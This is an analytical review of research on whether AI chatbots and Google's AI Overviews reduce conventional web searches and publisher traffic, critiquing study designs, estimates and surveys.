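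Padilla and colleagues' second check uses visits to email, shopping and news sites to gauge how active people are online. If adopters were just using their computers less after five months, these visits should have fallen too. The researchers report no significant change and conclude that taking up a chatbot left such visits unaffected, but their figures don't support so firm a conclusion. From week 20 onwards, the estimated fall was 778 page requests a week, from a starting level of 649. A fall larger than the starting level can arise if the comparison group's visits rose or if a few very heavy users distorted the result. The margin of error is about 1,600 in either direction, so the check can't rule out a steep general decline in computer use.

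Adjusting for these visits reduces the estimated fall in searches from 9.7 a week to 7.1, so some of the unadjusted decline may reflect less time at the computer. News visits are a questionable measure of time at the computer, because Blank and colleagues found that news was one of the categories where browsing time fell most after people adopted ChatGPT. But adjusting for email visits alone gives a similar estimate, a fall of 7.6 searches a week.

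Padilla and colleagues also argue that the delay makes an outside cause unlikely, because an outside event would have to coincide with adoption, leave searching unchanged for five months, and then reduce it. This is probably their best argument. Most life events don't follow that pattern, although the academic year is an obvious exception. They repeated the analysis without the earliest adopters and got similar results, which makes it less likely that an unusual group, such as the students who tried ChatGPT in its first weeks, produced the fall.

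In a further test, they gave each person a random adoption date and found no effect, which shows that seasonal patterns don't cause the method to report a fall in search use. The test doesn't address the objection about changing needs, because a random date also breaks any link between adopting a chatbot and losing a job or starting a course.

Blank and colleagues addressed the objection differently, using habits people had formed before ChatGPT existed. They estimated how well a chatbot could replace each website, then calculated the share of each household's 2021 browsing that went to the most replaceable sites. Households with a larger share were more likely to take up ChatGPT by the end of 2024. A job lost in 2023 can't have affected browsing in 2021, so the researchers used only the part of adoption that the 2021 habits predicted. Economists call such a predictor an instrument.

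One study compared the browsing of 42,886 households in 2022 and 2024. Adopting a chatbot reduced browsing time mainly in categories that a chatbot can readily replace, including search, while time on leisure sites rose. This supports substitution, and short-term changes in people's lives shouldn't distort the method. But the study measured time, and someone could spend fewer minutes on search engines while making just as many searches.

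The method also magnifies small errors. A one-unit increase in the researchers' logarithmic measure of 2021 habits raised the chance of adopting ChatGPT by only 1.9 percentage points. To estimate the effect of adoption, they in effect divide each change in browsing by 0.019, which multiplies it by about 50. A 2.9% difference in leisure browsing becomes an estimate that adopting ChatGPT more than quadruples a household's leisure browsing time, which is hard to believe. If the 2021 habits affected later browsing other than through ChatGPT adoption, for instance because children who did a lot of online homework in 2021 had left school by 2024, the calculation would multiply that effect by about 50 too.

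Shi and colleagues found that search use fell when households adopted ChatGPT, but they don't claim that adoption caused the fall. To get closer to a cause, they also studied what households that already used ChatGPT did when OpenAI gave them web search, on a date that OpenAI chose.

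## Changes in access and experiments that users did not choose

On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search to people without accounts. Events such as losing a job or starting a degree should be about as common among the households that gained access that day as among similar households that didn't. The rollout therefore avoids part of the problem that people take up chatbots when their needs are changing. If searches fall only among the households that gained access, ChatGPT Search is the most likely cause.

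Households had already chosen to use ChatGPT, so the result still depends on whom researchers compare them with. The rollout also only added web search to a chatbot that people already used, so it can show the effect of that feature but not whether having a chatbot at all replaces search.

### Comparing ChatGPT users with non-users

Shi and colleagues published two versions of their study of the rollout, with different results. In the July 2026 version, they pooled all three expansions and sorted households by the addresses that ChatGPT's website requests in the background. They used pages such as the billing portal to identify 84 paying households, which gained access in October 2024. Another 2,440 households mostly used ChatGPT while logged in and gained access in December. The remaining 1,358 mostly used it without an account and gained access in February.

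The researchers compared these 3,882 households with about 32,000 that had not used ChatGPT or Claude before each expansion. Relative to that group, the ChatGPT households made 3.14 fewer searches a week after gaining access, 9.4% below their earlier average of 33.5. From week 20 onwards, they made 5.7 fewer, or 17.0%. The two groups' searches had not clearly diverged beforehand.

The July version also shows how much a household's choice of when to start can inflate an estimate. When the researchers counted from the week a household began regular use of search-enabled ChatGPT, searches fell by 72.8% after twenty weeks, more than four times the 17.0% estimate. They attributed the excess to people starting when they had a lot to look up, and relied only on the direction of that result, not its size.

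They also made a narrower comparison between two groups that already used ChatGPT. Households with accounts gained access to web search in December, and those without accounts gained it in February. The account holders' searches fell by 4.9% on average and by 8.2% from week 20 onwards, about half the main estimates. The researchers concluded that comparing ChatGPT users with non-users might still reflect differences between people who adopt AI and people who don't. The 8.2% estimate has a separate problem, because by week 20 the households without accounts had also had web search for about three months.

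Search Engine Journal reported the 9.4%, the 17% and the two smaller figures, but the researchers have since replaced those numbers.

### Comparing ChatGPT users with Gemini users

In the November 2026 version, Shi and colleagues used only the February expansion. They compared 945 households that had used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Gemini but not ChatGPT, following both groups for the 18 weeks before the expansion and the 25 weeks beginning with it. ChatGPT use rose by 0.117 sessions a week more in the ChatGPT households than in the Gemini households. Conventional searches in the ChatGPT households changed by 0.00 a week relative to the Gemini households, with a standard error of 1.88, so the true relative change could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.7 fewer searches a week to 3.7 more.

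The July estimate of 3.14 fewer searches falls inside that range, so the November result doesn't refute it. The new estimate is much less precise because it uses 429 comparison households instead of about 32,000. But the earlier estimate could be precise and still wrong.

Suppose Carla took up ChatGPT in December 2024. In the week before the February expansion she makes 36 searches, more than usual, because people often search more when they first take up a chatbot. By May she makes 30. Dan, who has never used a chatbot, makes 20 in both months. Comparing Carla with Dan gives

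(30 − 36) − (20 − 20) = −6 searches a week,

and the July method would credit the whole fall to ChatGPT Search. But Carla's searches might have fallen anyway, as the novelty wore off and she learned which questions she could take to a chatbot. Elif took up Gemini in December and went from 34 searches to 28. Comparing Carla with Elif gives

(30 − 36) − (28 − 34) = 0.

Using Gemini households as the comparison group removes changes that come with taking up any AI assistant, but it can also remove some of the effect researchers want to measure. If Gemini now answers questions that Elif once typed into Google, and ChatGPT Search does the same for Carla, chatbots have replaced searches for both, yet the estimate can still be zero. The 0.00 therefore means that searches changed no differently, on average, in ChatGPT households than in Gemini households, and chatbots may still have reduced searches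 in both groups.

The November version also leaves out the people most likely to replace searches with ChatGPT. It excludes paying subscribers and account holders, who made up about two-thirds of the July sample, and heavy users have good reason to open an account. The remaining households gained only about one recorded ChatGPT session every eight or nine weeks. If each extra session had replaced two searches, households would have made 0.23 fewer searches a week, which is an eighth of the standard error and too small for the study to detect.

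### Light searchers and the 34-to-one ratio

The average of zero combines two groups that seem to have moved in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues split households at 18.5 searches a week, the median for the ChatGPT households before the expansion, and repeated the comparison for each group. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| | July version, all households | November version, all households | November version, light searchers | November version, heavy searchers |
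|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households that gained access | 3,882 | 945 | 492 | 453 |
| Comparison households | about 32,000 non-users | 429 Gemini users | 202 Gemini users | 227 Gemini users |
| Change in searches a week | −3.14 | 0.00 | −3.71 | +2.88 |
| Plausible range | −4.3 to −2.0 | −3.7 to +3.7 | −6.4 to −1.1 | −3.4 to +9.2 |
| Change in ChatGPT sessions a week | — | +0.117 | +0.109 | +0.127 |

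Light searchers made 3.71 fewer searches a week, down about 36% from around ten. The estimate for heavy searchers is positive but too imprecise to show a change either way. The two estimates differ by 6.59 searches a week, a gap unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.038).

The researchers suggest that the two groups use search engines for different purposes. Before the expansion, a larger share of light searchers' clicks from search engines went to online tools and a smaller share to social media. Chatbots can replace many online tools more easily than they can replace social media. After the expansion, clicks from search engines to online tools fell by about 46% across all the ChatGPT households, and clicks to consumer brands' sites fell by about 27%. These falls fit the explanation, but both were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero when the researchers used another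 method.

The size of the light searchers' fall is harder to explain. Dividing the lost searches by the extra sessions gives

3.71 / 0.109 = 34 searches lost for each additional ChatGPT session.

Hardly any chatbot session could replace 34 searches. Light searchers made only about ten a week, so a session would have to replace more than three weeks of their searches.

Much of the explanation is probably how the researchers counted sessions. They counted one when a browser loaded a conversation with its own identifying code. They note that people without accounts generate a negligible number of these loads, presumably because ChatGPT doesn't save their conversations. In ten months, only 348 of the panel's 45,386 households recorded such a load without an account. Yet 945 households were in the study because they had used ChatGPT without an account, and in July 2025 alone 936 panel households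 sent or began to send a message that way. The session count therefore misses most of the activity that the expansion was likely to increase. Much of the recorded rise may come from households that were counted only after they opened an account.

Shi and colleagues' data also suggest that a typical session has at least four messages, because people followed a link to a website in 5.4% of sessions but after only 1.3% of messages. That makes the ratio at most about eight searches per message, or about four if the count also missed half of the new sessions. Four is still high, but someone comparing insurance policies might well make that many searches per message.

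The lost searches also don't have to come from additional sessions. Before February, someone might have asked ChatGPT to suggest a restaurant and then used Google to check whether it was open on Mondays. After the expansion, ChatGPT could answer both questions in one conversation, so there would be one less search but the same number of sessions. The 34 is therefore not a displacement rate, even if every figure used to calculate it is accurate.

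Phone use, which Comscore's data leave out, could push the ratio in the same direction. If someone starts asking ChatGPT questions on a phone instead of searching on a laptop, the data would show fewer searches and no increase in sessions. But the data would look the same if they had moved their Google searches to a phone.

Chance also makes the ratio of lost searches to added sessions uncertain. If the true fall in searches is near the small end of its range and the true rise in sessions is near the large end, the ratio is about 7. With the opposite combination, it is about 100. The estimate also compares every later week with the single week just before the expansion, so anything unusual in that week would distort all the results. When the researchers used all 18 earlier weeks as the baseline, they found 2.81 fewer searches and 0.105 more sessions, or about 27 lost searches for each added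 session.

The fall among light searchers is good evidence that adding web search to a chatbot led some people to search less. But the 36% figure comes from comparing 492 households with 202, so it is a weak guide to how much other people's searching would fall.

### Outages and Italy's ban

When ChatGPT goes down, researchers can check whether people take their questions to search engines instead. Outages are useful for this because they affect everyone at once and end before people's habits or needs change. In July 2025 people sent ChatGPT roughly 100 million prompts an hour. If ChatGPT failed worldwide for an hour and people took a quarter of those questions to Google, Google would receive about 26 million searches on top of its usual 570 million or so, a rise of nearly 5%. Google could detect a rise of that size in its own logs, but it doesn't appear to have published such a measurement.

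Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* reports that on 10 June 2025, the day of a global ChatGPT outage, searches for the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek rose 109% to more than 2.1 million and searches for Claude rose 95%. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* gives the same 109% as a rise in DeepSeek's traffic, which is a different measure. If the figure refers to searches, the increase was about 1.1 million, less than 0.01% of Google's daily volume. These were navigational searches by people trying to reach another chatbot, so they show that some users wanted a replacement for ChatGPT, but not how many went back to looking things up on Google.

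*AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* covers an earlier global outage, in December 2024, but relies on Reddit discussions and has no search data. People who post on Reddit about losing ChatGPT are also likely to be among its most dependent users.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which began at the end of March 2023, lasted longer and affected a whole country while nearby countries kept access. Researchers could in principle have compared total searches in Italy with those in France or Spain. Three studies of the ban instead examined the output of software developers. They used search data only to look for signs that people were getting around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country.

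The earliest paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), used search data from Google Trends. Google Trends measures searches on a topic relative to all searches in a country, so it can't show a change in the total. If Italians had made 5% more searches of every kind during the ban, the Google Trends figures would have been the same.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports that the share of Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52.2 percentage points on 3 April, the first working day after Italy's ChatGPT ban, and that the rise faded over the next three days. The 52.2 presumably refers to Google Trends' scale, on which the highest value in a period is 100, since half of all Italian searches can't have been about VPNs. *Beyond Code* (2025) found a similar jump in VPN searches and estimated that Italian developers' productivity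 fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. People who kept using ChatGPT through a VPN would have made any return to Google look smaller.

Even a full count of Italian searches would be weak evidence of how chatbots affect search today, because ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began and most users couldn't search the web with it. The effect may also have been too small to detect. If 5% of Italian searchers used ChatGPT regularly and each made 20% more Google searches during the ban, total searches would have risen by only 1%, which the Easter holiday on 9 April could easily have hidden.

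### Experiments that assign a tool

Random assignment removes the problem of choice because the tool people get doesn't depend on their job or coursework. Early experiments used it to test which tool works better. Xu, Feng and Chen (2023), in *ChatGPT vs. Google*, randomly assigned 95 people to one of two tools built to imitate ChatGPT and Google Search, 48 to the chatbot and 47 to the search engine, and gave them information-seeking tasks. Among people using the search engine, the more educated did better, while people using the chatbot performed similarly regardless of education. The experiment took place before ChatGPT could search the web for most users. It also measured performance on set tasks, so it doesn't show which tool people would use at home.

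Later experiments have the same limitation. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), one group of students had ChatGPT and no search engine, while the other had Google with its AI features turned off and the major AI sites blocked. This design cleanly tests how each tool affects learning, but it doesn't measure whether students replace searches with ChatGPT, because they couldn't choose between the two.

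### Experiments that take chatbots away

Withholding chatbots from people who already use them comes closer to showing what they would do without them. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten knowledge workers in South Korea to give up chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. Five of the ten were graduate or undergraduate students in science and engineering. Participants went back to Google and found it laborious to think up and reword search terms. One said that ChatGPT delivered the answer "in one go", whereas with a search engine they had to plan how to get results in as few searches as possible. For questions like these, one prompt had probably been replacing several searches.

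For other questions, participants did not use Google. Some asked colleagues, one gave up on organising information, and another put tasks off until the study ended. The displacement rate for these questions was zero, at least during those four days. The researchers did not count searches, and they chose participants who depended heavily on chatbots, so the diaries show possible outcomes but not how common each one is.

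Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment between May and July 2026, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 US ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for 14 days or one day, and a Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services. The software also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device, to detect people who switched to their phones. Of those who finished the study, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully.

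The researchers were studying loneliness, which fell slightly more in the two-week group, and they report no count of searches. Their results still give some evidence of what people would do without AI. When the two-week group described how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. When someone asks a chatbot a question they would otherwise have asked a relative, Google does not lose a search.

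The same design could produce a displacement rate if researchers also counted searches. Suppose people in the two-week group sent 200 fewer prompts and made 50 more searches, on average, than people in the one-day group. The displacement rate would be 50/200, or 0.25. Counting searches in a browser is feasible, since researchers have already done it in a randomised experiment on Google's AI Overviews. The count would also have to include phones, or it would miss many of the searches people make when a chatbot is unavailable.

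The volunteers would still be unrepresentative. Zhao and colleagues accepted only users willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes those who value it most and may have moved the most questions away from Google. After three years with a chatbot, participants may also have lost the habit of searching, or they may postpone questions until the block ends. In either case, searching would rise by less than chatbots had originally reduced it, so the experiment would probably understate the long-run displacement rate.

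## Lost website visits and AI answers inside Google

Many website owners are counting fewer visitors from search engines. Chartbeat, whose traffic software runs on thousands of websites, found that publishers' page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Such declines are weak evidence that chatbots are replacing search, although people often cite them as proof. A website loses a visit when someone asks ChatGPT instead of searching, but also when someone searches Google as before and reads the answer on the results page.

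### Fewer visits without fewer searches

Suppose 10,000 Google searches a month bring a recipe site 2,000 visits, a click rate of 20%. If chatbots replace 3,400 of those searches, the site gets 6,600 × 20% = 1,320 visits. If people search as much as ever but Google's own answers cut the click rate to 13.2%, the site also gets 1,320. Its owner sees the same 34% fall in both cases.

Chatbots are unlikely to account for all of the 34% fall that Chartbeat measured. Among the before-and-after studies, Shi and colleagues found the largest fall in searching, 39%, in households that had used ChatGPT regularly for about five months. If all chatbot adopters cut their searching by that much, they would have to make 87% of all Google searches (0.34/0.39) to reduce the total by 34%. In Padilla and colleagues' 2023 panel, adopters made about 11%. That share has surely grown, and the searches chatbots replace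 may be unusually likely to lead to publishers, but 11% is far below 87%.

Some of the lost traffic never came through search. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) compared 30 newspaper websites with the 100 largest retail sites in its data. After August 2024, newspaper traffic fell 13.2% relative to retail traffic, but most of the decline was in visits from people who went straight to the newspaper's site rather than through Google. Some of those readers may now get their news from a chatbot, but that would not reduce the number of Google searches.

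### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

The strongest evidence on Google's own answers comes from a randomised experiment in Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit 1,065 people in the United States whose main search engine was Google and whose browser was Chrome. Participants installed an extension that recorded their desktop browsing for two weeks in January and February 2026.

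The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. It left Google unchanged for 396 people and sent 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. For the remaining 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of the people in the unchanged and hidden-overview groups either noticed no difference or weren't sure.

Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose overview was hidden. Overviews therefore reduced clicks by 38%, an estimate Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. Overviews also raised the share of searches that ended without a click to an outside site from 54% to 72%. On searches that produced no overview, the two groups made 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search, a difference small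 enough to be chance.

Across all searches, with and without overviews, people made 0.52 clicks per search when Google was unchanged and 0.64 when the extension hid the overviews. So AI Overviews reduced these users' clicks to websites by about a fifth. That is a large loss with no chatbot involved, but it is smaller than Chartbeat's 34%, and Google was already showing overviews at the start of Chartbeat's period. Changes in Google's ranking of news sites, or in readers' interest in the news, could explain part of the rest of Chartbeat's decline.

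The experiment also tested whether AI Overviews change how much people search. Participants who could see them made 98 searches on average over the two weeks, about 5 more than those who couldn't. The standard error is 8.6, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 12 fewer searches to 22 more. This is too imprecise to test Reid's testimony that people who use AI Overviews search more, since a 2% rise would be only two searches.

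The result is more useful for judging Fishkin's suspicion that Google's AI answers caused the 15% fall in searches per US desktop user by saving people a second or third search. If AI Overviews had cut searching by 15%, people who couldn't see them would have made about 115 searches. They made about 93, and the plausible range goes no higher than 110. Two weeks may be too short for people to return to old habits, but the experiment doesn't support Fishkin's explanation.

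In the June 2026 revision, described by PPC Land, informational queries made up 71% of searches, and the overviews had a clear effect on them. The estimates for navigational and transactional queries were small and uncertain. AI Overviews therefore take clicks mainly from searches that a chatbot could also answer. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries through Google and got an overview for 64.7% of those phrased as questions, but only 9.5% of the others. In Padilla and colleagues' study, searches containing a question word were also among those that fell most when people started using chatbots. A site that explains how to unblock a sink can lose visits to both ChatGPT and AI Overviews, and its visitor count can't show how many it lost to each.

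### What people click when a summary appears

Other researchers have observed clicks without controlling who sees a summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used browsing data that 900 US adults had agreed to share. They made 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, according to PPC Land. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. The AI Track's *What AI Search Traffic Means for Publishers and Creators* reports that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of the pages with a summary and 15% of those without one.

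Google objected to Pew's methodology and its set of queries. The summaries may not explain the whole gap in clicks that Pew found, since Google decides which searches get one, and people may be less inclined to click after a simple factual question anyway. But Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that this matters little. When the extension hid the overviews, searches that would have had one led to an average of 0.61 clicks, almost as many as the 0.66 for other searches. If the same was true in March 2025, the summaries caused most of the gap.

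The links inside the summaries make up for little of the loss. Agarwal and Sen found that these links received about 8% of all clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which used data from a browsing panel, also found that people very rarely click them.

However, among keywords with AI Overviews, the share of searches ending without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October, according to Semrush data reported by AdExchanger. People may be clicking more as they get used to the summaries. Or Google may have started showing summaries for more searches that usually end in a click, such as searches for a brand, which would raise the average click rate even if nobody changed their behaviour.

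### The Wikipedia estimate

Wikipedia is a useful test case because it publishes its traffic and covers the same subjects in many languages. Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024, months before it brought them to most other countries. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this delay to compare English articles with their counterparts in other languages.

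The February 2026 version of their paper estimated that AI Overviews had reduced English page views by about 15%, a figure that other researchers still cite. The October 2026 revision replaced it with an estimated fall of about 5% in visits from search engines (5.45% using German articles as the comparison and 4.82% using French ones).

The averages in the February version show why 15% was probably too high. Daily views of the average English article fell from 1,458 to 1,216 after Google began testing AI Overviews in March 2024, a drop of 17%. But the Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese versions fell too, from an average of about 153 views to 133, or 14%. The researchers subtracted the falls in views, not in percentages:

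(242 − 21) / 1,458 = 15%.

English articles had almost ten times as many views, so subtracting 21 removed hardly any of the decline that all the editions shared. Comparing percentage changes instead gives 1 − (0.834/0.865), or about 4%. The October revision compares percentage changes and counts only visits from search engines, whereas the earlier version counted all page views.

A comparison with Japanese articles still gives a fall of 16.5%. The researchers use this figure only as evidence of the direction of the effect, because the comparison covers a shorter period and Japanese readers differ more from English ones. The 5% is an average over all search visits to English Wikipedia, including those from countries without AI Overviews, so the effect on searches that displayed one was probably larger. The 5% could also include some loss to chatbots if English speakers took up ChatGPT faster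 than German and French speakers after May 2024.

Wikipedia has reported that its human visitors fell 8% in a year and linked the fall to AI in Google's search results (Greenberg, *Wikipedia Traffic Drops 8% Year-on-year as AI Dominates Search*). The 5% estimate makes it plausible that AI in search results caused a good part of the fall, but that estimate covers an earlier period.

Google's AI Overviews can increase activity on some sites. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compares Reddit communities that AI Overviews can cite with adult communities that Google excludes from them. Daily comments in the citable communities rose by 12% relative to the excluded ones. The gain was larger in communities where people share experiences and advice than in communities focused on facts, but most of the gain in the experience-based communities disappeared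 after Google launched AI Mode. A change in Google's page design can thus raise or lower a site's traffic even if chatbot use stays the same.

### How often ChatGPT sends people to websites

Publishers that lose visits from Google get few back from chatbots. Chartbeat found that page views from ChatGPT referrals more than tripled in the year to December 2025, but chatbots supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views. In Comscore's US desktop data for October 2024 to July 2025, Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Nearly three-quarters of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in those ten months, compared with about a tenth of households that searched on Google.

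The 5.4% and 31.1% figures have different units. If someone planning a trip makes four Google queries in one session and opens a website after two of them, the referral rate is 50% per query but 100% per session. If the same person sends ChatGPT four messages in one session and opens one link, the rate is 25% per message and 100% per session. Comparing ChatGPT's 100% per session with Google's 50% per query would suggest that ChatGPT sends people to websites more often, although it produced half as many visits.

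Shi and colleagues' appendix allows comparisons in matching units.

| Unit | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| One message or one query | 1.3% (July 2025) | 31.1% |
| One session | 5.4% | 55% to 83%, depending on what else people were browsing |

Google led to a website about 24 times as often as ChatGPT per question and 10 to 15 times as often per session. The widely quoted figures suggest a difference of only about six times because they compare Google's rate per question with ChatGPT's rate per session. Part of the gap comes from what people use each service for, since navigational searches are meant to reach a website and many ChatGPT prompts don't call for one. But a large gap remained when the researchers compared the two services within the same household and among sessions surrounded by similar browsing.

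The choice of unit also affects estimates of how much people use ChatGPT. Peec worked backwards from a visit ratio of 0.6%, assuming that 40% of Google searches and 5% of ChatGPT questions led to a click. Similarweb's figures for June 2025 give the same ratio, since The AI Track reports 1.13 billion visits from AI platforms to the top 1,000 websites and 191 billion from Google. With the rates per message and per query, Peec's formula gives

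0.6% × 31.1/1.3 = 14%

as the ratio of ChatGPT questions to Google searches. With the 5.4% session rate it gives 3.5%, but that is the ratio of ChatGPT sessions to Google searches. Both results are rough, because one question can lead to several visits and Shi and colleagues' data cover only US desktops. Still, a tiny share of referrals is compatible with a great deal of chatbot use.

Referrals to news sites are an especially poor measure of chatbot use. Websites that depend on advertising received a share of ChatGPT's referrals that was 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's, while reference sites received a larger share. If a news publisher gets almost no visitors from ChatGPT, that may be as much because of what it publishes as because of the size of ChatGPT's audience.

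### AI Mode and the edge of search

A person who reads an AI Overview has still made a conventional search. AI Mode is harder to classify because it is part of Google Search, but people can ask it follow-up questions as they would with ChatGPT. The Gemini app allows similar conversations outside Search. UCLA Anderson Review suggests that Google has been absorbing some chatbot-style use by answering longer searches phrased as questions itself.

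Google's latest figure for AI Mode, from May 2026, is more than a billion monthly users, but that measures only reach. Similarweb's estimate that AI Mode made up 6.8% of searches by October is more informative about volume. If that share applied to all of Google's 13.7 billion daily searches, AI Mode would handle about 930 million a day, around a third of the volume implied for ChatGPT by OpenAI's one-fifth claim.

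Suppose a person makes 100 Google searches a week, 40 of them for 20 tasks that take two searches each. The person then starts doing those tasks in conversation with an AI, sending two prompts for each.

| Where the conversations happen | Counting rule | Queries in Google's total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Mode | Every prompt is a query | 100 |
| AI Mode | Every conversation is one query | 80 |
| Gemini app | Conversations are not searches | 60 |
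| ChatGPT | Conversations are not searches | 60 |

In every row, the person has stopped making 40 conventional searches, and the websites that used to receive the clicks have probably lost most of them. Google's total falls by 40%, by 20% or not at all, depending on which AI the person chose and how Google counts.

Agarwal and Sen also had to choose a counting rule, and they treated each AI Mode conversation as one search, however many questions it contained. By that count, the people they sent to AI Mode made about 42 searches each, compared with about 91 for everyone else. The gap is partly because follow-up questions in a conversation weren't counted separately, and partly because many people uninstalled the extension or found a way around it. Those who stayed made 0.36 clicks to outside websites per conversation, fewer than the 0.52 per search on ordinary Google, even though one conversation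 could cover several searches.

This part of the experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing what happens when a conversation replaces every search. People who stayed with AI Mode rated their satisfaction with Google at 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.0 among people using ordinary Google, and the many who dropped out were probably even less satisfied. Some of the dissatisfaction may be annoyance at losing the choice, but the low rating also fits the idea that generated answers work poorly when people want a website, as in navigational searches.

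### Which findings about chatbots survive

Google's AI answers can't explain the 22% fall in searching that Padilla and colleagues found among chatbot adopters, because their data end in 2023 and Google didn't begin testing AI Overviews in ordinary search until March 2024. The AI answers probably don't explain much of Shi and colleagues' 39% estimate either, because both the adopters and the later adopters in the comparison group saw AI Overviews, and AI Mode opened to all US users only in the last ten weeks or so of the data. Both estimates are still uncertain because people's needs may already have been changing.

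The 15% fall in Datos's count of searches per US desktop user is harder to interpret. The experiment found no sign that AI Overviews caused the fall, but it can't rule out that they caused part of it. Publishers' losses are even weaker evidence that chatbots are replacing search, because AI Overviews alone can produce losses as large as those many sites report.

Studies that use data from 2026 will need more care, and will have to count AI Mode separately from ordinary results pages.

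## What people say in surveys

Query counts and browsing panels record what people did, but only on the services and devices they cover. In surveys, people can also report using chatbots on their phones or office computers and explain why they chose them over Google. About half of US adults now say they use a chatbot, around six times the share of households that opened ChatGPT in the busiest month of Comscore's desktop data. Much of the gap comes from differences in date, device, period and wording.

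### How many people use chatbots to find information

The best national figures come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. Pew asked, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?", and 49% answered yes. Of those, 86% said they used chatbots "to search for information", or 42% of all adults. Pew also asked all adults whether they ever read AI summaries "at the top of a search engine result"; 60% said they did, 30% said they didn't and 10% weren't sure.

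*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of Pew's panel, which Pew recruits by writing to randomly chosen addresses, so people can't volunteer themselves. Of the panel members sampled for this survey, 87% took part. But many people ignore the first letter, decline to join or drop out later, so the overall response rate is only 3%. Pew weights the answers to match the population on age, education, frequency of internet use and other characteristics, which should correct part of any resulting bias.

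Pew asked people whether they "ever use" a chatbot, but Southern describes the 49% who said yes as having "ever used" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and gave up would truthfully say no to Pew's question, but yes if asked whether they had "ever used" a chatbot. Pew did ask "Have you ever used" in August 2024, when 33% of adults said yes. The newer wording leaves out people who have stopped, so the rise from 33% to 49% may understate how fast chatbots spread.

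Neither wording shows how much people use chatbots. When Pew asked how often, 24% of U.S. adults said at least daily, 10% said several times a week and 15% said less often. A headline based on this survey could say that about half of adults use chatbots or that about a quarter use them daily.

The consulting firm Bain asked people to choose between chatbots and search engines, which Pew did not. *Why Consumers Choose an AI Chatbot over a Search Engine* (2026) reports Bain's September 2025 survey of 1,500 US consumers. In it, 56% said they "mostly or always" use search engines as their default search tool, and 16% said the same of chatbots. The other 28% presumably divide their questions more evenly or use neither much. Bain's question comes closer to measuring replacement, but the answers can still hide a large change. Someone who takes 40 of every 100 questions to ChatGPT and 60 to Google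 still mostly uses a search engine.

Chatbot use has grown in other countries too. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of people who had ever used a stand-alone generative AI system rose from 40% to 61%, and the share using one weekly rose from 18% to 34%. YouGov ran the 2025 survey online in June and July.

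The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey covered one kind of lookup, news. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes the people who get news from chatbots as a small but growing group. They made up 10% of respondents in 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, according to Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* gives a range from 4% in the UK to 14% in South Korea, with the US at 6%. Use was generally higher in countries where people already found news through search engines, social media and aggregators than in those where they went straight to news sites. This pattern is weak evidence about what individual readers gave up for chatbots. It might mean that chatbots mostly replace other intermediaries, including search engines, but Zhao and Berman found that newspapers lost mainly direct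 visitors.

### Younger and older people

Pew's age breakdown, from Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), shows the sharpest drop after 50.

| Share of US adults who | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use a chatbot | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use a chatbot at least daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Use a chatbot to search for information | 54% | 53% | 37% | 20% |
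| Read AI summaries in search results | 72% | 68% | 59% | 38% |

Dividing the third row by the first gives the share of chatbot users who look things up with a chatbot: 82% of those under 30, 87% of those aged 30 to 49, 88% of those aged 50 to 64 and 87% of those over 65. Older people are much less likely to use a chatbot, but those who do are at least as likely as young users to look things up with it.

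Bain found a similar pattern. About 76% of baby boomers and 55% of Generation X mostly or always use search engines, compared with 42% of both millennials and Generation Z. In both surveys, people in their thirties answered much like people in their twenties, which suggests that the change in habits is not limited to the very young.

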